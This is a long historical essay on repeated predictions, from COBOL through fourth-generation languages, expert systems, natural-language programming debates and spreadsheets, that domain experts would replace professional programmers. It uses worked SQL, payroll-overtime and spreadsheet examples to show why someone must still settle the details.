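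There is little evidence that managers read COBOL, let alone wrote it. The most favourable report comes from AIMACO, where John Jones claimed "at least some progress" towards all five objectives, including communication with management. He gave no figures, and he was describing his own project. Fletcher Jones was scornful, and the committee never tested readability. COBOL may still have helped managers in a more modest way, by letting them go through a printed program with the programmer beside them, as Hamming's friend did with the Navy simulation. Such sessions would have left few records.

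There is better evidence that COBOL created an occupation. Shneiderman listed a large and successful community of data processing programmers among COBOL's achievements, and said Sammet's assessment was similar. Introductory books good enough to teach COBOL to novices took a few years to appear, and they were for people who wanted to become programmers. By 1978 Sammet could not imagine most users leaving COBOL for another language, however much better, because they had invested so much in programs and training.

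The dependence claim clearly failed for COBOL. Organisations came to rely on COBOL for payrolls, billing and accounts, and professionals wrote and maintained most of these programs. Scientists using FORTRAN often already had the formula and wanted the answer for themselves. A payroll program served a whole company for years, and the accountant who understood the rules was busy running a department.

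### Did managers want to weaken programmers?

Some historians and sociologists think employers also liked these languages because they hoped to depend less on programmers. The historian of computing Nathan Ensmenger makes a version of this argument in *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010). According to Hemmendinger's (2013) review of the book, managers could see programming languages as a way to replace the "computer boys" with cheaper and less powerful workers, and English-like COBOL as a way to understand what programmers were doing. But managers also wanted the same languages to help skilled programmers finish difficult projects on time. Hemmendinger finds it unsurprising that no language met both expectations.

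There was certainly mistrust between managers and programmers. Ensmenger's *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* begins with a 1969 *Fortune* article, which said that managers tended to see computer people "either as mere technicians or as threats to their position and status". According to a review of the book in *Essays in History*, managers tried to fit programming into the usual corporate structure, while programmers tried to keep control of their work by setting up qualifications, certificates and professional associations. AIMACO's second objective, more effective control over systems development, also fits this reading, although controlling a project is not the same as weakening the people who work on it.

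The sociologist Philip Kraft went further in *Programmers and Managers* (1977), arguing that managers had deliberately "de-skilled" programming by breaking it into routine tasks so that they could hire less skilled, cheaper people. His main example was structured programming (building programs from a few standard patterns) rather than COBOL. He also wrote that management consultants had expected an alliance of top computer scientists and nonprogrammers, "such as managers or clerks", to replace most of the people who wrote application programs, but he acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

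In a scathing manuscript, *A book review* (1978), number 680 in his circulated series, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra complained that Kraft had stated his thesis with almost no supporting evidence. Kraft had followed his claim about the consultants with a quotation from an article on operating systems, but Dijkstra said that nothing in the article supported the claim. Kraft had also claimed that managers routinely got rid of experienced programmers to hire cheaper young ones. Dijkstra could not believe this of any manager he had met, because competent programmers were so scarce.

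His own explanation was that machines had taken over the clerical parts of programming and left the parts that were not routine. People had also become more ambitious about what they used computers for, so the profession needed more intellectual ability than before.

Dijkstra was right about the evidence, at least on the points he checked. But his reply also relied on personal experience, and he admitted that he might never have met the average software manager. He also had a stake in the dispute, as the best-known advocate of structured programming, which Kraft had attacked. Neither man gave the figures a proper test would need, which are programmers' pay, training and length of service before and after employers adopted such methods.

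COBOL's effect on bargaining power could also have gone either way. An employer with COBOL programs depended less on the one person who understood an old machine. But as Shneiderman pointed out, programmers could take their knowledge of COBOL from one organisation to another, which must have made it easier to leave for better pay. In 1959, Katz had given a simpler reason for wanting easier languages: the number of computers was growing much faster than the supply of programmers. That shortage gave employers good reason to want each programmer to produce more, whether or not they also wanted to control them.

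COBOL was meant for novices, but by the mid-1970s they needed something easier. EDP Analyzer (1975), a trade newsletter, reported on new languages one or more steps easier than COBOL and said that some of the improvements would let non-programmers create their own procedures.

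## "Application development without programmers", 1970 to 1990

By the early 1980s, a department that wanted a new program often had to wait years for its company's data processing staff to write it. According to EDP Analyzer's *Replacing Old Applications* (1983), managers had perhaps two years of new work queued, and in many organisations maintaining old programs took up 70 per cent of the programming effort. *The Opportunities of Fourth Generation Languages* (1983), by the market research firm INPUT, put the backlog at three years or more in many companies. It estimated that there was also an "invisible" backlog of about the same size, because people stopped submitting requests once the queue got too long. These unsubmitted requests were mostly for small jobs, such as a new report for one manager.

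Companies could not easily hire more programmers, because programmers were scarce and their salaries were rising fast. McLean (1979), in *End Users as Application Developers*, suggested letting the people who needed the programs develop them. This would remove the programmer as middleman and leave the data processing department with less to maintain.

### One request in SQL and in COBOL

The tools for this became known as fourth-generation languages. The first three generations were machine code, assembly language, and languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL. In a fourth-generation language, the user describes the report or data they want, and the software works out the steps.

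Suppose a sales manager wants total sales by region, but only for regions that sold more than $100,000. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce of IBM designed a language for such requests in 1974, and its modern form, SQL, needs four lines:

```
SELECT REGION, SUM(AMOUNT)
FROM SALES
GROUP BY REGION
HAVING SUM(AMOUNT) > 100000;
```

SUM adds up the amounts, GROUP BY asks for one total per region, and HAVING drops the regions whose totals are too small. A COBOL programmer would have to write instructions for roughly these steps:

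1. Describe the layout of the sales records and of the printed report.
2. Sort the sales file so that each region's records come together.
3. Read the first record, note its region and set a running total to zero.
4. Add the amount on each record to the total for as long as the region stays the same.
5. When the region changes, print the old region if its total is over $100,000, then reset the total and note the new region.
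6. At the end of the file, check the last region's total in the same way.

A programmer who forgets step 6 gets a neatly formatted report with the last region missing. Nobody can make that mistake in SQL, because the database software controls how the records are read.

The user still has to know exactly what to ask for. If the manager says "sales over $100,000, by region", this could mean regions with large totals or individual sales that were large. For the second meaning, the query needs the line WHERE AMOUNT > 100000 before GROUP BY, and no HAVING line. With six sales, the results are:

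| Region | Individual sales | With HAVING | With WHERE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | $60,000 and $30,000 | not listed | not listed |
| North | $70,000 and $50,000 | $120,000 | not listed |
| South | $110,000 and $20,000 | $130,000 | $110,000 |

Both queries run without an error message, and a manager who saw only one of the reports would have little reason to doubt it.

Chamberlin and Boyce meant their language for professional programmers and also for accountants, engineers, architects and urban planners. They thought these non-programmers would never become computer specialists but would be willing to learn such a language.

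### Martin's forecast

James Martin, a British consultant who had worked for IBM, gave the movement its slogan with his book *Application Development Without Programmers* (1981). The software developer Simon Willison reprinted part of the preface in *Application development without programmers* and enjoyed how closely it matched today's fears about AI. Martin wrote that computers had become cheaper than people, and that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers".

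Martin later estimated that application development had to become a hundred times more productive within ten years, according to Jacobson's (1986) master's thesis, *Fourth Generation Programming Languages*. Without any improvement, a company would have needed 100 programmers for every one it had. Martin thought the new languages typically made simple commercial work ten times faster, and up to 80 times faster in the best cases. With the typical improvement, a company would still have needed ten people for every programmer it had, and its own office workers were the obvious candidates.

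Jacobson, who relied heavily on Martin, expected end users, business consultants and systems analysts to create a growing share of programs. Until then, systems analysts had studied what a department needed and written a specification for programmers. Martin wanted analysts to build applications directly with users, and users to produce the simpler reports themselves.

The hundredfold figure was weak because it came from estimates of future computing power. A company that buys a computer ten times as powerful does not need ten times as many programs. It can run the same programs for more people, or run programs that are easier to write but less efficient. INPUT described companies whose use of processor time had grown tenfold in three years after they adopted fourth-generation languages. Some of the growth in computing power that alarmed Martin was therefore used to run the languages he recommended.

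Others promised more than Martin did. In February 1981, the British magazine *Personal Computer World* reported on a program from Somerset called The Last One. David Tebbutt (1981), in *The Last One*, wrote that it might be the last program a human being ever wrote, because it would turn a program design into BASIC code without bugs. But the user had to supply the design as a flowchart, a diagram of each step and decision, as Tebbutt (1981) explained two months later in *Development of The Last One*. The program could save its users from learning BASIC, but drawing a flowchart that covers every case is already a good deal of the programming. For the sales report, the flowchart would have included the check on the last region.

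Such products were hard to judge because there was no agreed definition of a fourth-generation language. Edgar Codd, who invented the relational database (the tables of data that SQL works on), complained that there was "no fourth generation language definition worth its salt". He criticised Martin's definition for not specifying what such a language should be able to do, which let any vendor claim to sell one. INPUT's *Application Development Tools* (1985) quoted him with approval and said the term had no meaning in the marketplace. By then Martin himself acknowledged that vendors had oversold some of the languages, which could not handle complex systems.

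### Faster to write, slower to run

INPUT estimated in 1983 that a fourth-generation language typically saved 80 per cent of staff time but needed at least 75 per cent more computer capacity than COBOL for the same work. Whether this saved money depended on how much the program would run. If a COBOL program costs $10,000 in staff time and $1,000 in computer time over its life, a fourth-generation language reduces the total from $11,000 to $3,750. If the program uses $20,000 of computer time instead, the total rises from $30,000 to $37,000. Scientists at Los Alamos had made the same choice in the 1950s, using SHACO for short problems and machine language for big ones.

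INPUT's figures came largely from interviews with companies and vendors. Misra and Jalics (1988), in *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, built the same application in COBOL and in two fourth-generation products for personal computers, dBase III and PC/Focus. The COBOL version needed the most code but ran clearly faster than the other two. The dBase III version took the least time to write, and the PC/Focus version took the most, even though it needed less code than COBOL.

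Sheidler (1988), whose company made PC/Focus, objected in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'* that the company had written, in 31 lines, the part Misra and Jalics found awkward. Mresse (1988), of Zurich University, questioned the experiment itself in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*. Misra and Jalics answered that they had never suggested fourth-generation languages were unnecessary. One application is too little to settle how fast the tools were. But if two computer scientists missed the vendor's 31-line solution, a sales manager would probably have missed it too.

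The most dramatic comparison from a working company comes from Lincoln National Life, an American insurer. Its data processing department estimated that a system to track money between assignment and payment would take 16 work-months in COBOL. While that project went ahead, one of the department's programmers built a version in a fourth-generation language in two weeks. The accounting department used it for three weeks, asked for changes, and kept using it until the COBOL system arrived. By then the accountants preferred the prototype, which included the improvements they had requested. The 16 work-months were an estimate, and a professional programmer wrote the prototype. But the accountants' preference is informative because they had learned what they wanted by using a program, much as Hamming said people do.

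### Information centres

Companies that wanted office workers to use the new tools set up "information centres" to support them. IBM Canada opened one of the first in 1974, with four analysts and a manager. The staff ran courses, sat beside people while they tried new queries, and sorted out their difficulties, but did no programming for them. The introductory course lasted two and a half days, and everyone who took it wrote at least one program for a real problem in their job. According to EDP Analyzer's *Supporting End User Programming* (1981), by 1981 the centre had eleven analysts, and more than 800 of the company's roughly 11,000 employees used it. These users accounted for a quarter of the company's computing.

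Over the same period, the share of effort that IBM Canada's information systems staff spent on maintenance fell from 70 to 32 per cent, and they moved on to larger projects. The company thought the centre had helped, though other changes over those seven years may have contributed. IBM's employees were also probably more comfortable with computers than most workers.

People with no programming background wrote useful programs. At Lincoln National, an employee in the law department's library began using the office system in May 1979 and wrote her first program a month later. It picked out the references on a subject, sorted them, and printed the abstracts and where colleagues could find the full texts. The company's chief financial officer set up the files and reports to replace a quarterly report about two inches thick. Mouser Electronics, a parts distributor with one programmer, had over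 800 programs on its system, many of them short ones written by other employees.

This part of Martin's forecast came true. By the early 1980s, office workers were producing many of the reports and queries that they would once have had to request. Professional programmers had never got round to much of this work, and most were happy to give up the rest. Office workers soon did a large share of it in spreadsheets, which arrived in 1979.

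EDP Analyzer had not heard any supporter of end-user programming propose that users take over large, complex applications. Users at the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, came closer than most to doing so. The bank's analysts studied the profitability of its services with a COBOL system from the mid-1960s, and in 1980 they asked for a better one. The data processing department agreed to update it if the analysts could describe their needs fully, but they couldn't. Instead, they went to the bank's information centre and built the replacement themselves in FOCUS, a fourth-generation language, with help from several consultants.

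Working part-time, they took about 15 months. They found the coding easy. What surprised them was the rest of the job:

- The system needed security features that they had not expected.
- Internal auditors had to examine it, because the bank might later use it to bill customers.
- The large number of transactions made testing difficult.
- To reduce running time, they had to split the data into many smaller databases and write procedures to keep these in step.

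They succeeded and went on to maintain the system. The Irving Trust case is therefore stronger evidence for the dependence claim than anything from COBOL's early years. The information centre still decided to encourage other users to do the same only for small systems. For large databases, its answer was "probably not".

### Who the end-user programmers were

John Rockart and Lauren Flannery of MIT studied who was doing the programming at seven companies. *The Management of End User Computing* (1981) reported on the first, which they called Apex, and they published the full study in 1983. Apex made information processing products, and more than 3,000 of its employees used a shared computer through terminals, mainly with APL, the terse language that Hamming had criticised. Rockart and Flannery interviewed about 30 of these users.

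Rockart and Flannery estimated from their early data from the other companies that 70 to 80 per cent of users only ran programs that other people had written, often by choosing from menus. About 10 per cent wrote programs for their own use, which at Apex would mean around 300 people.

Another 5 to 10 per cent had become programmers without the title. Typically, a financial analyst or market researcher learned APL, got good results, began to receive requests from colleagues, and brought in others to help as the requests grew. Several of these people spent more than 80 per cent of their time writing code. The manager of one group said people had done their own programming when APL first arrived, but had gradually turned to these local experts.

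Apex limited the size of its professional support staff, but other departments could hire outside help or retrain their own employees. The new programmers appeared on the organisation chart as analysts, so a count of programmers by job title would have missed them.

They also worked without the rules that data processing staff had to follow, and most did not consider documentation part of their job. One employee had written and maintained a model that turned the company's budget into sales targets. Regional analysts broke the targets down with their own APL programs, and the results went into the reports that determined salespeople's bonuses. Nobody had documented the model adequately, and if it had failed, Apex could not have calculated the bonuses as usual.

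Apex depended on software from outside the data processing department, as the dependence claim predicts. But much of it came from people who had largely stopped doing the job they had trained for. Rockart and Flannery reported that many of them felt like "citizens without a state". Some worried about their careers because they were falling behind in finance or marketing without becoming computer professionals.

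The study also showed why people put up with this. Users at Apex faced long waits for the COBOL staff, and one APL programmer said development would not begin for at least eight months. The users knew their own programs cost more to run but thought the speed and control were worth it. The official plan was to rewrite useful prototypes in COBOL, but often nobody did, because the department had already paid for one version and did not want to lose control of it.

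### SQL and CASE in professional hands

SQL followed the same pattern as APL at Apex, on a much larger scale. Simple queries on one table stayed easy, but businesses spread their data over many tables, and combining them correctly takes practice. Missing values also cause mistakes. A sale with no recorded amount satisfies neither AMOUNT > 100000 nor AMOUNT <= 100000, so a query using either condition leaves it out.

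A simple-looking query can also need a great deal of computing. EDP Analyzer warned of this in 1981, and one vendor said that data processing professionals had to tune some users' programs. Companies came to employ database administrators for such tuning, and programmers put SQL inside the applications they wrote. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey of software developers, about half said they had used SQL in the past year. Many accountants and scientists write SQL too, but the people most likely to be fluent in it are those who use it all day, whether their title is developer or analyst.

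The makers of computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools tried to reduce the backlog by building tools for professionals. An analyst drew diagrams of a company's data and processes, and the tool checked that they were consistent with each other. The most ambitious products, known as integrated CASE, were supposed to generate the finished program from the diagrams and make sure the two still matched as either changed. If this had worked, companies would have needed analysts who understood the business and very few programmers.

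The British consultancy Butler Cox (1990) told its clients to treat the claims for these tools with caution, since many of the tools were at an early stage. It advised them to plan a move to integrated CASE without fully committing to it, and to keep using fourth-generation languages in the meantime. Later evidence supported this caution. In 1992 the software researcher Chris Kemerer quoted an estimate that 70 per cent of CASE tools were unused a year after companies introduced them. The US General Accounting Office, which examined the Defense Department's plans in 1993, found little evidence that the tools improved quality or productivity.

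Part of the trouble was the effort of learning a new method along with the tool. The idea itself also had a problem, which Fred Brooks and David Parnas had raised in the 1980s against automatic programming in general. A diagram can show that payroll calculates social security tax without showing what happens in the week when a worker passes the $4,800 limit. For the program to get that week right, somebody must add the rule to the diagram, which then becomes about as hard to write as code.

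### Expert systems

Expert systems offered domain experts a more direct role. They replaced the step-by-step program with a large set of rules for what to conclude or do under certain conditions, and a general program that chose which rules to apply. In principle, an expert could supply the rules much as they might explain the job to a trainee.

The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began in 1978 for Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold its VAX computers in many combinations of parts. For each order, someone had to check that the customer had asked for everything needed and work out where each part would go. One of XCON's rules, in simplified form, was:

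*If* the current task is to assign disk drives, a drive has no connection yet, a suitable connection has room for another drive, and the type of cable is known, *then* assign the drive to that connection.

Digital began using XCON in January 1980, when the system had fewer than 800 rules. Virginia Barker and Dennis O'Connor of Digital estimated in 1989 that XCON and related systems were bringing the company a net return of more than $40 million a year.

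But the experts did not usually write the rules. A new specialist, the "knowledge engineer", interviewed them, turned their answers into rules, tested the rules on real cases and went back with questions. Experts often find it hard to explain how they reach a decision, and may leave out a condition because it seems obvious to them. The knowledge engineer therefore did much the same job as the programmer whom Hamming had hoped to remove.

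Maintenance was the larger burden. Digital kept introducing products, and each one brought new parts and restrictions. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. They also reported that the system still worked well but was becoming harder to change.

A new rule could interfere with older ones, even though in theory people could add rules one at a time without touching the others. A rule about disk drives might apply in a situation that an older rule was written to handle, and the order in which the program applied them could change the result. A technician could tell whether a finished configuration was right, but predicting what a new rule would do among 6,200 others required knowing how the whole system worked. Digital began rewriting XCON in a new language,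 RIME, which made programmers state more clearly when each group of rules should apply.

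## Can a plain description replace a program? The argument from 1966 to 1988

Fourth-generation languages and expert systems spared people from writing out many of a program's steps, but users still had to put their requests in a form the software accepted. Some researchers hoped to remove that requirement too, so that a payroll manager could describe a job in ordinary English and the machine would write the program.

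Jean Sammet, who had helped to design COBOL, made a "personal plea" for programming in English in *The use of English as a programming language* (1966). Mark Halpern, who worked at the aerospace company Lockheed, defended the idea at a conference that November. In *Foundations of the case for natural-language programming* (1966), he wrote that the usual contrast between sloppy natural language and precise formal notation was too simple. He found it "far from clear" that a notation modelled on mathematics would solve any pressing problem in practical programming. His doubt was reasonable, at least about business computing. But he also wrote that he often had to argue with the supporters of natural language as well as its opponents.

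### A machine that fills in the gaps

Robert Balzer of the University of Southern California tried to build such a system. In *Imprecise Program Specification* (1975), he wanted experts who were not programmers to describe an application directly to a computer, "thus eliminating, ultimately, the need for programmers". That was the last of four uses he planned. Until then, a programmer would still write the final program from the precise specification the system produced.

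His test case was a 14-sentence English description of a real system for distributing messages to offices. Balzer assumed that people leave out a detail either because it doesn't matter or because only one reading seems possible to them, so the missing detail should usually be easy to find. One sentence gave the rule "replace all line feeds with spaces" (a line feed is the character that starts a new line) without specifying which part of the message this applied to. The next sentence mentioned editing the text portion, so Balzer's system could infer that the rule applied to the text. The rule also left out how many spaces to use. Balzer's method was to assume that the number didn't matter and use two, which was harmless because a later step removed redundant spaces.

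When a phrase had two possible meanings, the system could wait for more information or ask the user. Balzer also planned to let it assume one meaning and go back if that failed, but this part did not exist yet.

Balzer reported one misreading by his own team. The description said that the number of copies sent to an office was "a function of" whether the office had to act on the message or only needed the information. The team took this to mean that nothing else affected the number, but the description meant that other things did too. The resulting program would have sent the wrong number of copies, and the user could have discovered this only by watching what it did.

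Balzer called the approach "far from producing practical results". The researchers converted the English into a structured form by hand, because no software could do it, and they ignored the speed of the finished programs. Ten years later, *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) still listed two jobs besides translation: obtaining the specification and checking that it was what the user intended.

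### Time and a half over 40 hours

Wages were a popular example. The magazine Computers and People (1976) showed a system named GENIE turning instructions for a simple "Wage Report" into programs in six languages, including FORTRAN and COBOL. A short instruction can leave out much of a real payroll rule.

An employer might write "Pay time and a half over 40 hours", meaning that each hour after the fortieth earns one and a half times the normal rate. Someone who works 46 hours at $20 an hour then gets 40 × $20 plus 6 × $30, or $980. A single line of code can do this. Other weeks are harder:

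| Case | What the sentence leaves open | Pay | Who could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker gets 8 hours' pay for a public holiday and works 36 hours, all at $20 | Do the holiday hours count towards the 40? | $920 if they do, $880 if they don't | The manager responsible for pay policy |
| The worker spends 30 hours in the warehouse at $20, then 16 hours driving at $30 | Which rate does the extra half apply to? | $1,140 with the warehouse rate, $1,170 with the driving rate, $1,150.43 with the week's average | A payroll accountant who knows the pay agreement |
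| The company pays for 38 hours at $20, then learns of 4 more. The worker has since done a full 40-hour week | Do the 4 hours belong to the old week or the new one? | $100 extra for the old week, $120 for the new | The accountant, with someone who knows what the program stores |

The law or a union contract may already answer some of these questions, but then somebody has to know what it requires. The employer would also have to define the period over which overtime is counted. A worker who does 50 hours one week and 30 the next has ten hours of overtime if the company counts each week separately, and none if it counts them together.

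The late correction differs from the other two cases because it depends on the old week's hours. If the program overwrites each week's hours with the next, it loses the record of the 38 hours the worker had already done and cannot work out the $100. An accountant could easily choose the old week without realising that the program had to keep the old figures.

Instructions like this usually work when managers give them to payroll staff. Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who had worked at MIT on a software assistant for programmers, explained why in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992), a reworking of their 1988 article about the "cocktail party" version of the idea. In this version, a user who knows only the application writes a brief request, and a system that knows only programming turns it into an efficient program. They objected that a request can be brief only if the recipient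 knows at least as much about the subject as the sender, since the recipient has to understand the terms and supply whatever is missing.

Their example was a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager writes a short, vague requirement. An accounting expert expands it into a detailed one that other accountants can check. A systems analyst, who needs to know a good deal about both accounting and programming, translates this into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting.

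Rich and Waters also thought that no requirement could be complete. Someone might specify that a cash machine should take a card, ask for a password and an amount, and pay out the money, but leave out how the bank protects its list of passwords from its own staff, or what the machine should do if the line to the central computer fails. People sometimes compared requirements to legal contracts, and Rich and Waters replied that contracts work only when both sides act in good faith. An automatic system would likewise have to make reasonable assumptions and explain them so that the user could correct them.

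They did not expect a system to do this for every subject, because it would have to be an expert in every field, and they saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was close to that. Designers therefore had to give up one of three things: direct use by people who were not programmers, coverage of all subjects, or full automation.

### What a formal notation prevents

Edsger Dijkstra thought that programming in natural language was the wrong goal even if someone could build a machine that understood it. In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979), he accepted that the machine would take on more of the work but denied that this would leave less for people, because the two also have to communicate and a badly chosen interface can make more work for both.

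Dijkstra saw formal symbols as a privilege because the few simple rules for using them exclude a great deal of nonsense. In English, "half of ten plus six" can mean either 8 or 11. In FORTRAN, the writer has to choose between `(10.0 + 6.0)/2.0` and `10.0/2.0 + 6.0`, and leaving out one parenthesis produces an error message. He thought ordinary language feels natural because people can easily use it to make "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious".

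His evidence came from the history of mathematics. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures, and that algebra in the Muslim world died when it went back to words. Progress resumed with the symbols of Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. He guessed that if computers had accepted only natural language from the start, computer scientists would have needed perhaps a few thousand years to arrive at a usable formal system.

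This is weak historical evidence, because Dijkstra covered two thousand years in one paragraph and considered no other explanation. Mathematicians also still write much of a proof in ordinary sentences and use symbols where they need them. His point that formal rules exclude mistakes is stronger, but they catch only some. The COBOL payroll program with a missing V followed every rule of the language, and so did both of the SQL queries about sales over $100,000. Dijkstra himself said that a machine with a formal language would still carry out nonsensical instructions.

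A programmer who writes an overtime rule in a formal notation has to settle whether paid holidays count toward overtime, but may do so without noticing. Adding up all the paid hours, for example, counts holidays even if the programmer never thought about them.

David Parnas, another software researcher, objected to the term "automatic programming". In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the US government on software for the Star Wars missile defence programme, and sent eight short essays with his resignation. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, traced the term to a paper that Saul Gorn wrote in the 1940s, when programmers still punched holes in paper tape themselves. Gorn concluded that automatic programming was feasible. He meant an assembler, which would let the programmer write a code such as CLA and have the computer punch the right holes. People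 later used the term for FORTRAN. Parnas concluded that the term had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

He went on to argue that if a specification describes the steps, writing it is already programming. If it describes only the result, the program that the machine produces from it is usually very slow, and people make mistakes in such specifications too. And for Star Wars, nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification that anyone could trust.

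Parnas was right about the history of the term, but a higher-level language can still change who writes programs, as FORTRAN did for scientists. The speed problem mattered most for systems with strict deadlines, such as missile defence, and companies were already accepting slower programs in order to use SQL and similar languages. His point about specifications is harder to refute. Once someone has answered every question about overtime, the answers are as exact as a program, even if they are in English.

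### Brooks's arithmetic

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, asked in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) how much programming could possibly gain from better tools. He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself and remains in any language. For example, deciding whether holiday hours count towards the 40 is just as hard in English as in machine code. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as having to choose a memory cell for each number, and FORTRAN had already removed much of it.

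If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total, removing all of it leaves 1 − *a*, so the work goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The gain is twofold if half the work is accidental and fourfold if three quarters is. A tenfold gain would require nine tenths of the work to be accidental. Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time, which would limit the gain to less than twofold. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

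If writing code takes 29 per cent of a developer's week, the higher of the recent estimates, removing that work would make the developer about 1.4 times as productive. This is a rough use of Brooks's formula, because developers make some essential decisions while writing code, and some debugging is accidental work.

Brooks traced part of the essential difficulty to rules that software has to follow, such as those for payroll, which different people made at different times. He also thought that clients do not know what they want and "usually do not know what questions must be answered". Even with a software engineer's help, they could not write a full and correct specification until they had tried some versions of the program. The accountants at Lincoln National, for example, discovered what they wanted by using a prototype.

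Brooks allowed some exceptions. Programs could already generate sorting programs, and programs for solving some differential equations, from a statement of the problem. But these problems had only a few parameters, many known methods of solution, and clear rules for choosing between them. He could not see how to extend the approach to ordinary software.

Brooks's bound limits how fast the work gets done, but it has little bearing on who can do it. A payroll accountant might be able to do everything in a small project except write the code, which is 30 per cent of the work. A tool that removed that 30 per cent would make a professional only about 1.4 times as fast, but it would let the accountant produce a working program without help. Brooks could therefore be right about productivity while Hamming was right about the expert in the field.

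### Changing the program later

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought both sides paid too much attention to the text. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the understanding that programmers build up, which he called a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. People who have a theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how to fit in a change.

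He gave the example of a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group had the annotated program, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, although the compiler already had facilities for the job and the documentation discussed them at length. The original group saw the problem immediately and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without this advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

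Naur concluded that a program "dies" when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it still runs. He thought new programmers could not recover that understanding from documents alone, and that they would usually do better to discard the old program and solve the problem again.

This is a serious difficulty for plain descriptions, because a description is another document. Someone who later takes over the payroll might read that holiday hours do not count towards the 40 hours required for overtime, without learning that the company agreed to this in return for a higher holiday rate. If the company then cut the holiday rate, only someone who remembered the agreement would know to look at the overtime rule too.

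Naur's evidence was only two cases from his own experience or that of people he knew, and the second group still built its compiler. Programmers also routinely take over unfamiliar programs, though often slowly and with mistakes. His argument supports keeping the same people involved, but they need not be professional programmers. The analysts who maintained their own system at the Irving Trust Company knew why the bank wanted each figure, which was part of the theory that an outside programmer would have had to learn from them.

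### Does it have to be a programmer?

These arguments make a strong case that someone must settle the details, but they do not establish that this person must be a programmer. The manager and the accountant could settle the first two overtime cases themselves if somebody asked them. Programmers contributed partly by knowing the notation and partly by knowing what to ask.

A machine with broad knowledge that proposes defaults and asks questions could take over much of both. Rich and Waters objected that no machine was an expert in every field, but most of that objection no longer holds because language models now have some knowledge of nearly all fields. General knowledge of payrolls doesn't include what this company agreed with its drivers, though, so somebody at the company still has to supply that.

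Brooks's limit applies to tools that only help people express what they have already decided. A machine that asks whether holiday hours count does some of the essential work by raising a question the client might have missed. Dijkstra assumed a machine that obeys nonsensical instructions, and one that questions them would avoid many of the mistakes he worried about. But if the machine chooses an answer without telling anyone, the user is in the same position as with Balzer's message copies. Naur's objection depends on whether the machine can explain and justify the program and change it in a way that fits. He believed that a theory was "inextricably bound to human beings", but he defined it by what its owner can do, and a machine could in principle do those things.

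Defaults also carry a risk. If a payroll program leaves 40 questions open and the machine's default is right 95 per cent of the time, two defaults will be wrong on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is about 13 per cent (0.95^40). An experienced payroll accountant who reads the list will probably find the mistakes, as long as the machine describes its choices in terms of pay rather than code. Someone who knows little about payroll may accept all 40, and so may an accountant who gets tired of reading them.

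Parnas's point still holds, because an accountant who checks 40 rules and keeps them up to date is doing a kind of programming. Rich and Waters predicted that "end users will become programmers", because people would still have to write, debug and maintain whatever they gave the machine. Their example was the spreadsheet. Although Brooks doubted automatic programming, he thought the best strategy for many organisations was to give office workers personal computers with good general-purpose programs, including spreadsheets, and "turn them loose".

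## Spreadsheets, 1979 to the 2010s

The spreadsheet remains the strongest case for the prediction that domain experts will replace professional programmers. Millions of office workers who had never used COBOL or a fourth-generation language took it up in the 1980s. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston released VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, in 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983 and Microsoft Excel in 1985. *Twinkling lights and nested loops* (Nardi and Miller, 1991) puts spreadsheet sales since 1986 at about five million copies, more than any other kind of personal computer software except text editors.

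### How a spreadsheet works as a program

A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, with letters for the columns and numbers for the rows. Each cell can hold a label, a number or a formula that works out its value from other cells. With a second worker added, the payroll from the COBOL example would look like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Employee | Hours | Rate | Gross | Deductions | Net |
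| 2 | 417 | 38.5 | 2.50 | `=B2*C2` | 12.25 | `=D2-E2` |
| 3 | 418 | 40 | 3.00 | `=B3*C3` | 15.00 | `=D3-E3` |
| 4 | Total | | | | | `=SUM(F2:F3)` |

The user types the formulas for the first worker and copies them down, and the software changes B2 to B3 and so on. The screen shows the results in place of the formulas, so F2 reads 84.00, F3 105.00 and F4 189.00. If the user corrects the first worker's hours to 40, the software at once changes the gross pay to 100.00, the net pay to 87.75 and the total to 192.75.

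To recalculate cells in the right order, a spreadsheet program has to track which formulas use which cells. VisiCalc simply went through the grid in a fixed order, by rows or by columns, so a formula that referred to a cell later in that order could show an old result until the user recalculated again. Later products worked out the right order from the formulas.

A spreadsheet user doesn't have to compile or run the program as a separate step, because every entry runs it. In 1962, a COBOL programmer could wait more than an hour for the compiler before finding out whether a program worked.

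Some of the mistakes in the COBOL payroll cannot happen in a spreadsheet. The clerk types the decimal point and sees it on the screen, so nobody can leave out the V that marked its place. Each worker has a row, so no misplaced READ sentence can print one person's pay next to another's number. Other mistakes can still happen. If the clerk types 83.5 hours instead of 38.5, the spreadsheet calculates pay for 83.5.

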